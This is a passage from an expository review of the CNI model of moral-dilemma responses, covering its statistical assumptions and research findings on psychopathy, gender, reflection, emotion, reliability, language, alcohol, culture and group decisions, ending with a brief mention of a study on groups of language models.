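| High | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.44 |

In the low-scoring group, p1 − p2 is 0.08 and p3 − p4 is 0.10. Their average, 0.09, matches the published C. For N, Liu and Liao (2021), in *CAN Algorithm*, derive a similar formula from the equations, dividing the average of p3 − p1 and p4 − p2 by 1 − C. This gives 0.33 ÷ 0.91 = 0.36, which also matches the published value. In these data, the program's maximum likelihood estimation gives nearly the same results as plain averaging.

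### What a good fit establishes

Because there is one more rate than there are parameters, the model makes one prediction that the data can contradict:

p1 − p2 = p3 − p4

In words, consequences must change the rate of action by the same amount whether the norm forbids the action or requires it. Suppose that in the footbridge illustration, people push the man 30 percentage points more often when this saves five people from death than when it saves them from minor injuries. They must then catch the falling man 30 points less often when catching him leads to five deaths than when it leads to only minor injuries.

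Researchers use the statistic G² to measure how far the data depart from this prediction. It is zero when the predicted and observed rates match and grows as they diverge. With a single prediction to test, a G² above 3.84 is a significant misfit at the usual 5 per cent level. Across all of Lu and colleagues' participants, p1 − p2 was about 0.14 and p3 − p4 about 0.10. This gave a G² of 0.95, and if the model were right, chance would produce a value at least that large about a third of the time.

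Gawronski and Ng report that the model has fitted adequately in all but a few studies. This is a modest achievement, because the model uses three parameters to explain only four rates. After Gawronski's online keynote *Consequences, Norms, and Generalized Inaction in Moral Dilemmas*, a reader asked whether the I parameter might capture every influence other than consequences and norms. Gawronski replied that I concerns action and inaction by definition, because its branches lead to the same choice in all four types of dilemma. He also accepted that a good fit does not rule out further influences on people's answers.

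One kind of error escapes the test altogether. Suppose that norms which forbid an action influence people more than norms which require one, so that N is 0.60 for the forbidding norms and 0.40 for the requiring ones. Let C be 0.30 and I be 0.50, which means no general preference for inaction. The four rates of action are then:

p1 = 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.44

p2 = 0.70 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.14

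p3 = 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.79

p4 = 0.70 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.49

These rates are the same as Anna's. The standard analysis would fit them perfectly and give an N of 0.50 and an I of 0.60, which would indicate a mild preference for inaction even though these people have none. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer point out that researchers using the standard design cannot detect such violations of invariance or tell how much they distort the estimates. Adding participants would not help, because the two explanations predict the same answers.

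### Comparing groups and individuals

To test whether two groups differ on a parameter, researchers fit the model twice, once with separate values of C, N and I for each group and once with that parameter held equal across the groups. The restricted version can never fit better, but it should fit only slightly worse if the groups really have the same value. A rise in G² of more than 3.84 counts as evidence of a difference.

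When Lu and colleagues forced N to be equal in their two groups, G² rose by 16.96, far beyond this threshold. Equating C raised it by only 1.31, and equating I by 2.38. They concluded that the people with high Internet addiction scores gave more utilitarian answers because they were less sensitive to norms. They had already found a lower D in this group using PD analysis, and in the CNI analysis most of that difference comes from N. But a sizeable difference in C or I could have gone unnoticed, because the low-scoring group had only 38 people. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that group's C ran from 0.03 to 0.15.

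The same method can compare a parameter with a fixed value. Researchers routinely test C and N against 0, the value at which consequences or norms have no influence. They test I against its neutral value of 0.5, since it can show a bias toward either inaction or action. Across all of Lu and colleagues' participants, C and N were clearly above 0. I was 0.45, significantly below the neutral value, so this sample slightly preferred action.

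These analyses pool the answers of many people. With the original set, each person answers only six dilemmas of each type, so one changed answer alters a rate by 17 percentage points. Gawronski called this the model's major limitation because it prevented researchers from correlating the parameters with personality traits. The set of 48 dilemmas doubles the number of answers from each person, which makes it practical to estimate the parameters for individuals.

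### What C, N and I mean

C reflects whether answers change with the overall balance of costs and benefits. In the immune-deficiency dilemma, that balance includes the student's life as well as the lives or stomach cramps of everyone else. Benefits are either greater or smaller than costs, with no finer gradations in the design, so C does not measure how many lives a person would want to save before agreeing to a sacrifice.

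Gawronski and Ng define the norms behind N narrowly, by the immediate effect of the action. They do so because "always maximise benefits" is also a moral norm in a broad sense, and anyone with a high C follows it. N is the tendency to reject an action that directly harms someone and to support an action that directly prevents such harm, whatever happens to other people later. Giving the student a deadly drug causes immediate harm, and sending her home for treatment prevents it. N does not measure adherence to norms about honesty, fairness or keeping promises, so a low N is no evidence that someone disregards moral rules in general.

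I is the hardest of the three parameters to interpret. It could be a simple response bias. Every question asks whether to act, so someone who habitually answers no will have a high I even if the habit has nothing to do with morality. But a high I could also reflect the rule "first, do no harm", which Gawronski and Ng recognise as a deontological principle. A hospital director who follows this rule strictly will not give the student a deadly drug. He may also refuse to move her, because moving her could infect others, while leaving her there requires no harmful act. A person who cares more about not causing harm than about preventing it will show the same pattern, and Gawronski and Ng accept that I captures this asymmetry.

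The N and I parameters can both be called "deontological", while only C fits the central idea of utilitarianism. Gawronski and Ng avoid the term "deontological" when they discuss CNI results because the same influence can affect the two parameters differently.

### A description of answers

The tree looks like a sequence of thoughts in which a person considers the consequences, turns to the norm if the consequences do not settle the matter, and finally falls back on a habit of acting or not acting. Several researchers have read it as a psychological theory of this kind. Baron and Goodwin (2020), in *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, describe it as a proposal about different psychological processes that lead to different choices. Liu and Liao object that feeling torn between consequences and norms is essential to a dilemma, and that people who considered them one after the other would never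 feel torn.

That would be a good objection to a theory of how people think, but Gawronski and Ng insist that the parameters describe only patterns of behaviour. As in process dissociation, the order of the forks does not imply an order in time. The 2017 paper contributed to the confusion by calling the CNI model a model of "moral decision-making". Gawronski and Ng's review uses the more accurate phrase "moral-dilemma responses".

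Three hospital directors might all refuse to give the student the drug and agree to send her home. One is horrified at the thought of her death, another is applying a rule from medical school, and the third is worried about being sued. Their answers would contribute equally to N. A high N therefore doesn't prove that someone reacted emotionally, nor does a high C prove that they calculated carefully.

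Researchers can still use the parameters to test theories about mental processes, but they have to derive the prediction from the theory. Greene's dual-process theory, for example, implies that cognitive load should lower C.

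## Gender, psychopathy, reflection and question wording: results from 2017 to 2024

Gawronski and colleagues tested this prediction in their 2017 paper and also used the model to study gender, psychopathy and question wording. They ran two studies on each of the four topics. Each study had between 184 and 201 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

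By May 2023, when Gawronski and Ng searched the literature for their review, researchers had used the CNI model in 67 studies with 16,532 participants. Gawronski and Ng pooled the results on a topic if two or more papers covered it and together provided at least four results. They expressed every result as a correlation, treating 0.10 as small, 0.30 as medium and 0.50 as large. In a comparison of two equal groups, a correlation of 0.10 corresponds to a gap of about a fifth of a standard deviation. These are their estimates for the four original topics, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets:

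| | C | N | I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher psychopathy | −0.147 (−0.229 to −0.062) | −0.454 (−0.534 to −0.366) | −0.163 (−0.213 to −0.113) |
| Women compared with men | 0.077 (−0.080 to 0.230) | 0.504 (0.117 to 0.758) | 0.272 (0.061 to 0.460) |
| Decisions compared with judgements | 0.005 (−0.087 to 0.098) | −0.150 (−0.234 to −0.064) | 0.215 (0.094 to 0.330) |
| More cognitive reflection | 0.082 (0.020 to 0.143) | 0.118 (0.035 to 0.200) | −0.001 (−0.080 to 0.078) |

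Gawronski is an author of many of the pooled studies, so the estimates are not an outside check on his results.

### Psychopathy

The traditional score could not show why people with psychopathic traits accept more sacrifices in trolley-type dilemmas. In the 2017 studies, participants who scored high on psychopathy had lower values on all three parameters than low scorers. Their answers depended less on consequences and norms, and they were more willing to act regardless of either.

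The pooled data show the same pattern, with N much the most strongly affected. The correlation of −0.454 is nearly three times the size of the 0.16 that Marshall and colleagues found between psychopathy and the traditional score. One reason is that the traditional score combines influences that work against each other. A low N and a low I both make people more likely to accept a sacrifice, while a low C makes them less likely to. The following values are invented, but they show how this can happen:

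| Psychopathy | C | N | I | p1 | p2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| High | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.28 |

In trolley-type dilemmas (p1), the high-psychopathy group accepts the sacrifice somewhat more often, so it appears more utilitarian even though its answers depend less on consequences. The difference between the groups is much larger when the benefits are too small to justify the harm (p2).

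When a reader of his online keynote asked about these results, Gawronski replied that it makes "no sense" to call psychopaths disposed to utilitarian judgement. He was right, but the further claim that they are less utilitarian than other people is less secure. The pooled correlation between psychopathy and C is small, and several studies in China, Poland, Britain and the United States did not find it. *Do High Psychopaths Care More about Moral Consequences than Low Psychopaths*, for instance, found that Chinese participants with high psychopathy scores had a much lower N than those with low scores but did not differ significantly on C. Baron and Goodwin suggest that some psychopathy effects may come from how people interpret ambiguous dilemmas. The pooled studies also drew on students and people recruited online, so they provide little evidence about offenders.

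*Psychopathy and Moral-Dilemma Judgment* examined four facets of psychopathy separately in a preregistered study of 443 people. According to Gawronski and Ng, the link between psychopathy and N came mainly from the affective facet, which includes callousness and lack of remorse, and the interpersonal facet, which includes lying and manipulation. The other two facets, which include impulsiveness and delinquency, mattered less. Poor impulse control is therefore unlikely to be the main reason why people with psychopathic traits disregard norms in these dilemmas.

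Gawronski and Ng also describe an experiment on whether people high in psychopathy misunderstand what society condemns or understand it but don't share the standard. Some participants said whether they personally found each action acceptable, and others said whether society would. If psychopathy affected only personal standards, it should have been unrelated to predictions of society's view, and this was roughly the result for I. For C, the differences linked to psychopathy seemed to come mainly from beliefs about what society approves, and for N they came from both those beliefs and personal standards.

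Low empathy may explain some of the rest. In four studies, people with more empathic concern had higher N scores, but their C and I scores did not reliably differ. These are only correlations, but they fit the result for callousness.

### Gender

Friesdorf and colleagues found higher D in women, which could have come from higher N, higher I or both. In the two 2017 studies, women scored higher than men on both N and I. Women also scored higher on C in one study, but the other found no difference.

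Researchers later compared men and women in China and Japan. Women had a higher N in both countries, but a higher I only in China. The pooled estimates, which combine these two samples with the two from 2017, suggest that women's higher D comes from both a higher N and a higher I. They give no good evidence that either sex cares more about consequences.

The size of the difference on N is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0.117, a small effect, to 0.758, an enormous one. Even the central estimate of 0.504 looks too high, because it implies a gap of about 1.2 standard deviations, twice the 0.57 that Friesdorf and colleagues found for D in a much larger dataset.

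Part of the excess may come from the method. A pooled CNI analysis treats every answer as independent, but one person's answers to 24 dilemmas tend to resemble each other, so the analysis overstates the precision of each group's parameters. Researchers who use that precision to calculate a standardised difference, as Gawronski and Ng did for results reported without an effect size, can overstate the difference. The same problem can affect other comparisons between groups.

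The Chinese study of psychopathy found no significant gender difference on any parameter. However, it reports only that the p-values were above 0.01, so a difference could still have been significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

Friesdorf and colleagues attributed women's higher D to stronger emotional reactions to harm. The CNI results do not test that explanation directly, but they limit the forms it can take. A simple aversion to harmful acts would make women less willing to act in general, which would raise I, but it would not by itself make their answers depend more on whether a norm forbids or requires the action.

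### "Is it acceptable?" and "Would you do it?"

Earlier studies comparing moral judgements with moral decisions in traditional dilemmas had given inconsistent results. In the 2017 studies, Gawronski and colleagues asked some participants whether the action was acceptable and others whether they would perform it. Participants asked whether they would perform the action had a lower N and a higher I, while C did not differ reliably between the groups. Later studies in the United States and Britain found the same pattern.

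In a trolley-type dilemma these two effects oppose each other, because a lower N makes people more likely to accept the sacrifice and a higher I makes them less likely to. They can cancel out completely. Suppose that C is 0.20 for both questions, but that people have an N of 0.60 and an I of 0.40 when they judge, and an N of 0.50 and an I of 0.52 when they decide. The rates of choosing action would be:

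| | Forbidden, benefits greater (p1) | Forbidden, benefits smaller (p2) | Required, benefits greater (p3) | Required, benefits smaller (p4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Decisions | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.79 | 0.59 |

Question wording makes a difference only when a norm requires the action. In the immune-deficiency story, people would be as willing to give the deadly drug as to call it acceptable, but less willing to send the student home than to call that acceptable. A researcher who used only forbidden actions would therefore conclude that the wording makes no difference. Process dissociation would not help, because D would be 0.76 for both wordings.

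Gawronski and Ng conclude that people are more averse to action, and less sensitive to norms about immediate harm, when they decide what they would do than when they judge whether an action is acceptable. Some of the difference may come from what the questions mean. A participant can think it acceptable to send the student home and also acceptable to keep her in quarantine, but he has to choose one when asked "Would you do it?" This would lower the rate of yes answers to decision questions even if people were no more averse to acting.

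Carron, Brigaud and colleagues (2024), in *Being blind (or not) to scenarios used in sacrificial dilemmas*, gave 334 French psychology students three dilemmas, including the footbridge case, either with the usual story or as bare questions. The story made students more willing to carry out the sacrifice themselves but did not change how appropriate they thought it was. Willingness seems to have risen partly because the story made the sacrifice look more likely to work. All three dilemmas involved forbidden killings that saved more lives, so the experiment cannot show whether the story changed C, N or I. It does confirm that researchers should not treat questions about willingness and appropriateness as interchangeable.

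### Cognitive load and reflection

Gawronski and colleagues ran two studies of 194 people each to test whether cognitive load lowers C, as Greene's theory implies. Participants answered the dilemmas while doing either a hard or an easy memory task. The harder task raised I and had no significant effect on C or N.

This result did not fit the theory well, and it also showed how the traditional score could have produced misleading support for it. Anna, from the earlier example, has an I of 0.60 and accepts 44 per cent of sacrifices. If load raised her I to 0.80 and changed nothing else, she would accept only 37 per cent. The traditional score would make her seem less utilitarian, as the theory predicts, though her answers would depend on consequences as much as before.

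Other tests gave mixed results. In one German study, time pressure lowered C. In a follow-up by the same researchers, telling people to think carefully rather than answer quickly and intuitively had no significant effect on any parameter. Polish participants who did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems with tempting wrong answers, had a higher C. In American samples, people who enjoy effortful thinking had a higher N.

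Gawronski and Ng pooled all the evidence on reflection and found small positive links with C and N and none with I. If the estimates are exactly right, reflection accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation in C and about 1.4 per cent of the variation in N. Gawronski and Ng emphasise that the link with N is larger, but the confidence intervals overlap so much that there is little evidence of a real difference. The estimates also combine very different ways of manipulating or measuring reflection, including a memory task, a time limit and a lasting preference for thinking hard.

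Wider research on traditional dilemmas gives the theory no more support. Rehren found that cognitive load, time pressure and similar manipulations shifted answers in the predicted direction overall, but not significantly. The effect was also not significant for personal dilemmas like the footbridge case, which many researchers consider the best test of the theory. He concluded that these results undermine one important line of evidence for it.

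### Thinking about reasons

Load and time limits change how much people can think. In *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, Ng, Luke and Gawronski (2023) instead changed what people thought about. They gave participants the set of 48 dilemmas and asked whether each action was acceptable. Some participants had to think of reasons that would justify their answers, while others were told to trust their first gut reaction. In the last experiment, a third group had to take a moment to think about their gut reactions, so that the researchers could separate the effect of thinking about reasons from that of thinking in general.

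| Experiment | Instruction | C | N | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 165 American online workers | Trust intuition | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| | Think about reasons | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| 2: 249 American students | Trust intuition | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| | Think about reasons | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| 3: 503 British online workers | Trust intuition | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| | Think about intuition | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
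| | Think about reasons | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.59 |

Thinking about reasons raised N in all three experiments, two of which were preregistered. Thinking about intuitions did not raise it. C and I rose significantly only in the second experiment. Across all 917 participants, N was 0.61 for those who thought about reasons and 0.56 for everyone else, while C and I were almost identical in the two groups. The traditional score did not differ significantly between the groups, so an ordinary trolley study would have missed the effect.

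The theory had suggested that people who look for reasons would instead become more sensitive to consequences, on the assumption that reflection mainly produces cost-benefit reasoning. A rival view holds that moral reasons are only excuses people invent after intuition has determined their judgement, which implies that looking for reasons should change nothing.

Ng and colleagues note that their participants may not have been thinking about moral rules. The experiments show only that the pattern of answers changed. The researchers did not ask participants to report their intuitions, because doing so might have led them to look for reasons.

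The experiments do not rule out a simpler explanation. Participants in the reasons groups may have chosen answers that would be easier to defend, because only they expected to explain their answers at the end and, as Ng and colleagues note, people generally think better of someone who follows norms than of someone who maximises outcomes. The extra group in the third experiment does not solve this problem, because its members knew they would not have to explain themselves. An experiment in which every group expects to give an explanation would be a better test.

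In the third experiment, the average time people took differed by less than 5 per cent between the three groups. Ng and colleagues take this as evidence that the content of thought matters independently of its amount. It could also mean that many people in the intuition group ignored the instruction and deliberated anyway, in which case the experiment underestimates the effect.

The effect remained when Ng and colleagues reversed the order of C and N in the model, when they removed five stories with possible flaws, and when they used the CAN algorithm, which calculates all three parameters at once. But it was much smaller with the CAN algorithm and without those stories, so its direction is better established than its size.

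### Happy music

Earlier trolley research had found that happy people give more utilitarian answers. Supporters of the dual-process theory attributed this to happiness dampening the negative emotion people feel at the thought of causing harm. Gawronski, Conway and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of incidental emotions on moral dilemma judgments*, tested this explanation in six experiments with 727 American students. They used music to make students happy, sad or angry, and ran two experiments comparing each mood with a neutral one.

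Happy music lowered N without affecting C or I. Sad and angry music had no significant effects. Happy participants' answers therefore depended less on whether the norm forbade or required the action. They did not become more willing to act in general, as they should have if happiness had only weakened a general aversion to harmful action. Gawronski and Ng suggest that happiness weakens the negative feeling people have about violating a norm, whether by acting or by doing nothing.

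In studies of Chinese students, writing about an experience of guilt raised N, while writing about an envious situation lowered it. Both emotions are unpleasant, so the effect must depend on something more specific than how good or bad a person feels.

### How dual-process theory fares

A CNI result can count against Greene's theory only if we also assume which mental process produces which pattern of answers. Deliberate weighing of costs and benefits corresponds naturally to C, but an emotional reaction against causing harm is harder to match to a parameter. Gawronski and Ng think it is closest to I, because someone who is averse to causing harm should be reluctant to act whether a norm forbids the action or requires it.

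If they are right, part of the evidence fits the theory. Reflection has a small positive link with C and none with I. I is also higher when people decide what they would do themselves, perhaps because imagining themselves in the situation strengthens the emotional reaction. Acute stress raised I in a study of Chinese students, though it also raised N.

N is harder for the theory to explain. It rises when people think about reasons, and it falls when they make personal decisions or listen to happy music. If norm-following answers came from automatic emotion, they should not become stronger with reasoning or weaker with personal involvement. Gawronski and Ng conclude that the theory is "incomplete, if not incorrect".

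A defender can reply that they have defined the emotion too narrowly. Suppose the hospital director is distressed by the thought of the student's death, not just by the thought of killing her. His distress would lead him both to withhold the deadly drug and to send her home for treatment. N measures this pattern, but he could produce it without thinking about norms. Such distress would also explain why N is higher in people with more empathic concern and lower in callous people, and happy music might lower N by making the student's death less distressing.

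This is a good reply, but it changes the theory. Greene introduced the emotional reaction to explain why people will throw a switch but not push a man off a bridge. One person dies in both cases, so distress at the death cannot explain the difference. The theory would then need both distress at the death and a separate reaction to how the harm is caused. Even then, it would not explain why thinking about reasons raises N, unless people were reasoning about how to defend their answers to others.

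Defenders can also give up the idea that only deliberation makes people sensitive to consequences. *Dual processes and moral conflict* reports three experiments in which people answered dilemmas while doing a demanding second task. When the utilitarian and deontological answers conflicted, people were less confident and found the choice harder, and the second task did not reduce this effect. The paper concludes that intuition suggests both answers, even to people who end up giving the deontological one. This view can explain why load left C unchanged in 2017. But it predicts less than Greene's original version, because it no longer gives a clear prediction of how slowing people down or distracting them would affect either kind of answer.

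The main evidence for the theory came from behaviour, including how people under cognitive load and patients with brain damage answered, so behavioural results can also count against it. Dismissing CNI results because the model is only about behaviour would therefore be the least convincing defence.

Greene has drawn ethical conclusions from his theory, so the dispute matters to ethics as well as psychology. Dale and Gawronski (2022), in *Brains, trains, and ethical claims*, set out his argument. Greene holds that automatic reactions are reliable only in situations for which evolution, culture or personal experience has prepared us. Problems such as climate change and global poverty are too new for that, so he thinks we should rely on conscious reasoning instead. Because he holds that utilitarian judgements come from conscious reasoning and deontological judgements from emotion, he concludes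 that we should trust the utilitarian ones more.

Dale and Gawronski use the CNI findings to dispute the last step. If reasoning can also make people follow norms more closely, then a deontological judgement is not necessarily an automatic reaction, and Greene cannot discount it on that ground. The reasons experiments give this objection limited support. N rose from 0.56 to 0.61, which suggests that deliberate thought contributes to norm-following answers but does not show what produces most of them.

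## Reliability, trolley answers, behaviour and groups: tests from 2018 to 2025

Most early CNI studies compared groups. The original 24 dilemmas give only a very rough score for any one person, so researchers needed more dilemmas to study personality traits.

### Twice as many dilemmas

Anna's true C is 0.30. If she answers six dilemmas of each of the four types, and each answer is drawn independently using her rate of action for that type, the standard error of her estimated C is about 0.18. About one time in three, the estimate would fall below 0.12 or above 0.48.

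Körner, Deutsch and Gawronski published a set of twelve stories in 2020 that doubled the number of dilemmas to 48. With twelve answers of each type, Anna's standard error falls to about 0.13. The gain is modest because the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of answers. Halving the original error would take 96 dilemmas, and few participants would read that many carefully.

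Körner's group used individual scores in four studies with 723 American online workers. People who attached more importance to being moral scored higher on both C and N, as Conway and Gawronski had found for U and D. Religious participants scored lower on C but no higher on N, which contradicts the common view that religious people refuse sacrifices out of greater respect for rules. When Gawronski and Ng added an Iranian study, the link between religiosity and C narrowly missed significance.

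Questionnaires about people's general readiness to act or hold back did not consistently predict any of the parameters, even the I parameter (preference for inaction), which seemed the most likely to be related. The C parameter did not correlate with impartial beneficence, a belief in equal concern for everyone's welfare, which Kahane and colleagues measure with the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale. The average correlation across six studies was −0.07. Gawronski and Ng compare this with the familiar gap between what people say and what they do. It may also be that changing one's answer with the harms and benefits in a hospital story has little to do with concern for distant strangers.

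The Oxford scale is unlikely to be at fault. Ni, Burns and colleagues (2023), in *To kill or not to kill*, reviewed measures of life-and-death moral decisions and found only two psychometrically sound, including the Oxford scale, though they considered its scope limited.

### Stability over a month

Luke and Gawronski measured 195 American online workers twice, one month apart, to test whether their scores were stable over time. Gawronski and Ng report the results along with Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently a person responds across a test's items. Researchers often treat 0.70 as the minimum acceptable alpha.

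| | Correlation between sessions | Alpha, first session | Alpha, second session |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| N | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| I | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.37 |

If the scores follow bell curves, a person who scores in the top half of the sample on N has about an 82 per cent chance of scoring in the top half again a month later. The chance is 80 per cent for C but only 63 per cent for I. It would be 50 per cent if the two scores were unrelated.

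Two noisy measurements of a trait cannot be expected to correlate perfectly, even if the trait is perfectly stable. With alphas of 0.53 and 0.37, the expected ceiling is the square root of their product, 0.44, and the observed correlation of 0.41 is close to it. The calculation is only a rough guide, since the same formula gives ceilings for C and N that the real correlations exceed, but it suggests that the preference for inaction behind I may be fairly stable and that the dilemmas measure it badly. For someone with a C of 0.25 and an N of 0.60, only 30 per cent of answers, about 14 out of 48, depend on I.

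Unreliable measurement makes real correlations look weaker. If the I parameter had a reliability of 0.41 and a true correlation of 0.30 with some trait, researchers would on average observe a correlation of about 0.19. For the C parameter, the same true correlation would appear as 0.27. A failure to find a link between I and a trait is therefore weak evidence that no link exists, and I is too unreliable to classify an individual as averse to action. Comparisons of group averages, such as the finding that people are more reluctant to act when they decide than when they judge, are much safer because they do not depend on ranking individuals correctly.

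Even C and N are less dependable in some samples. In the retest study, openness to experience correlated with all three parameters, extraversion with C and agreeableness with N. Luke and Gawronski found the same associations in another 240 online workers, but among 250 American students only the link between agreeableness and N remained. Gawronski and Ng attribute the failures to replicate mainly to the student sample's lower internal consistency and narrower range of scores.

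### Predicting answers to the trolley problem

The CNI stories are more realistic than the trolley problem, so the model's parameters might not predict answers to it. Paruzel-Czachura and Farny gave 702 Polish participants both the CNI dilemmas and the switch and footbridge cases. Gawronski and Ng reanalysed the data with a regression, which estimates how strongly each parameter predicts an answer when the other two are held constant.

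| | Switch dilemma | Footbridge dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Higher C | More willing to act, stronger link | More willing to act, weaker link |
| Higher N | Less willing to act, weaker link | Less willing to act, stronger link |
| Higher I | No significant link | Less willing to act |

The result for the I parameter needs some caution, because I is the least reliable parameter and finding a significant link in one dilemma but not the other does not by itself prove that the links differ.

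Far fewer people will push the man than throw the switch, and Gawronski and Ng cite a study that found this gap in all 45 countries it covered. They suggest that consequences may matter more in the switch case, while norms and a general reluctance to act may matter more in the footbridge case. This agrees with Ludwig and colleagues' experiments, in which the features of the footbridge case lowered U and raised D. Since D mixes N with I, the Polish data also suggest that both are involved.

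Greene's theory can explain the result for I if that parameter reflects an emotional reaction against causing harm. It less easily explains why N also had a stronger link with the footbridge answer.

The regressions identify which people are more likely to push, but they cannot establish why the average person is less willing to push than to throw a switch. That gap could be 30 percentage points even if each parameter predicted both answers equally well. The regressions also do not explain why a norm against killing should carry more weight on the bridge, when one person dies in both cases. Foot's and Thomson's questions about means, side effects and rights remain open.

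### Lying about a coin

Predicting one hypothetical answer from others is a fairly easy test. Gawronski and colleagues describe research on whether traditional dilemma answers predict real conduct as "rather mixed and inconclusive".

Ng and colleagues examined dishonest behaviour in two preregistered studies of 273 and 270 American online workers, using reports of coin flips. In such tasks, participants can earn money by misreporting a flip that nobody else sees. The researcher cannot tell whether a particular person lied, but can test whether people with certain traits report more wins than expected by chance. Participants with a lower N were more likely to report dishonestly. N also correlated with honesty-humility, a personality trait that includes sincerity and a lack of greed.

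The result is surprising because N measures sensitivity to norms about immediate harm, and a false report about a coin harms nobody in that way. N may also reflect a broader respect for rules. Alternatively, low honesty-humility might make people both more willing to lie for money and less responsive to the norms in the dilemmas. A correlation cannot show which explanation is right, but it does link N to behaviour with real money at stake.

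### "Might" instead of "will"

In the usual trolley story, pushing the man will certainly save the five. An earlier study had found that people accept fewer sacrifices when told that the outcomes "might" happen. A change in any of the three parameters could explain this. People may give less weight to uncertain costs and benefits (lower C), fall back on rules when they are unsure (higher N), or worry more about losses and avoid acting (higher I).

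Gawronski and Ng describe four preregistered experiments that tested these possibilities with 1,100 British online workers. Changing "will" to "might" lowered C and had no reliable effect on N or I. The result was the same whether people judged the action or decided what they would do.

This is good evidence that C measures sensitivity to consequences, because changing the described consequences affected C but not the other parameters. It does not show that people calculated expected outcomes. Someone who was certain that the push would kill the man, and who cared only about the number of deaths, would still push him if the chance of saving the five was above one in five. The word "might" gives no probability, so participants with the same values could answer differently because they assumed different probabilities.

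The finding also makes the uneven certainty in the immune-deficiency story more concerning. If uncertainty lowers C, then C should be lower in the quarantine versions than in the drug versions, which would violate the assumption of invariance. Researchers would need to match the certainty of the outcomes across versions to rule this out.

### Foreign languages and alcohol

Several studies had found that people give more utilitarian answers in a foreign language. Nadarevic, Klein and Dierolf (2021), in *Does foreign language alter moral judgments?*, cite an earlier pooled estimate that put the effect at about half a standard deviation for the footbridge dilemma and almost zero for the switch dilemma. One explanation was that moral norms come to mind less readily in a foreign language, which should lower N. Another was that people give more weight to consequences, which should raise C.

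Białek and colleagues tested 634 Polish students, some of whom read the dilemmas in English, German, Spanish or French. Those who read in a foreign language did not give more utilitarian answers on the traditional measure, but both their C and N were lower. Nadarevic and colleagues point out that people who struggle to understand a story may answer more randomly. The CNI equations support this explanation. If Anna answered a fifth of the dilemmas at random, her C would fall from 0.30 to 0.24 and her N from 0.50 to 0.37, while her rate of accepting sacrifices would rise only from 44 to 45 per cent.

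The same arithmetic could affect other CNI findings. Random answers lower C and N and bring I closer to 0.5, so careless participants can look like people who care little about outcomes or norms. If they also answer a psychopathy questionnaire at random, they may score fairly high on it. Carelessness could therefore explain some of the link between psychopathy and the parameters in online samples, though it would not explain why callousness matters more than impulsiveness.

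Nadarevic and colleagues tested for the foreign-language effect in two preregistered studies of German speakers, who read the dilemmas in German or English. In the first, 64 people judged all four versions of eight stories, including the footbridge case and another dilemma that had produced the effect before. The researchers also tested participants' English and their understanding of the stories. In the second, each person in a much larger sample answered only four dilemmas. Neither study reproduced the effect or found reliable changes in C, N or I.

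Gawronski and Ng pooled these results with those from Poland, Iran and a further sample of German and English speakers. The average correlations between foreign-language use and the parameters were −0.059 for C, −0.046 for N and 0.017 for I, none significant. A large effect on any parameter is unlikely, but a small reduction in C remains possible, since its confidence interval runs from −0.213 to 0.098. Some meta-analyses of traditional dilemmas still support a foreign-language effect, but the one Gawronski and Ng cite found only a very small effect, and only in personal dilemmas.

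The null result for alcohol is even clearer. Researchers in French bars had found that people with more alcohol in their blood gave more utilitarian answers. This was hard to explain with dual-process theory, because alcohol should make it harder to override an emotional reaction. Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues followed up by randomly assigning 329 Polish adults to drink alcohol, plain juice, or juice sprayed with alcohol to make it seem alcoholic. In the alcohol group, a person weighing 70 kilograms received about 112 grams of alcohol at 40 per cent strength. After 51 minutes, the participants answered the CNI dilemmas and both trolley problems.

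Alcohol had no significant effect on the trolley answers or on any CNI parameter. The experiment used higher doses and a much larger sample than the bar research, and random assignment removed differences between heavy and light drinkers. Gawronski and Ng suggest that people who drink heavily despite the harm to themselves may care less about harm in general.

A testosterone study by Brannon and colleagues shows that such correlations can mislead. Among 200 American students, those with naturally higher testosterone had a lower N, but those given testosterone through the nose had a higher N than those given a placebo.

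### Comparing countries

Speckmann and colleagues compared 392 online workers in the United States and Japan. They expected higher values of all three parameters in Japan, on the theory that Japanese people more often define themselves through their relationships with others. A second comparison used the Chinese and Japanese samples in which researchers had studied gender differences, alongside American data from 2017. Gawronski and Ng summarise the findings:

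| | C | N | I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan compared with the US, first study | Lower in Japan | No significant difference | Higher in Japan |
| Japan compared with the US, second study | No reliable difference | Lower in Japan | Higher in Japan |
| China compared with the US, second study | No reliable difference | Lower in China | No significant difference |

The higher I in Japan was the only difference found in both studies. Although I is a poor measure of individuals, its average over hundreds of people can still be accurate. Speckmann's study did not support the proposed explanation. The Americans scored higher than the Japanese on both independent and interdependent views of the self, and neither score was significantly related to I.

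The differences in C and N are too inconsistent to support any general claim about national moral attitudes. The second study compared Chinese university students with Japanese online workers and with Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, so age, education and experience with surveys could have affected the answers as well as nationality.

### Decisions made by groups

Committees, juries and medical teams make many moral decisions. Earlier research had found that groups accept sacrifices more readily than individuals do. In experiments by Keshmirian and others, people judged dilemmas alone, then in groups of four or five, and then alone again. The group judgements were more utilitarian than either set of private ones, so agreeing as a group had not permanently changed members' minds.

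*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) extends this research to groups of language models and reviews several explanations for the human result. Groups may reason better, or discussion may reduce stress and negative emotion. Feeling connected to a partner may also make people more willing to agree to a sacrifice.

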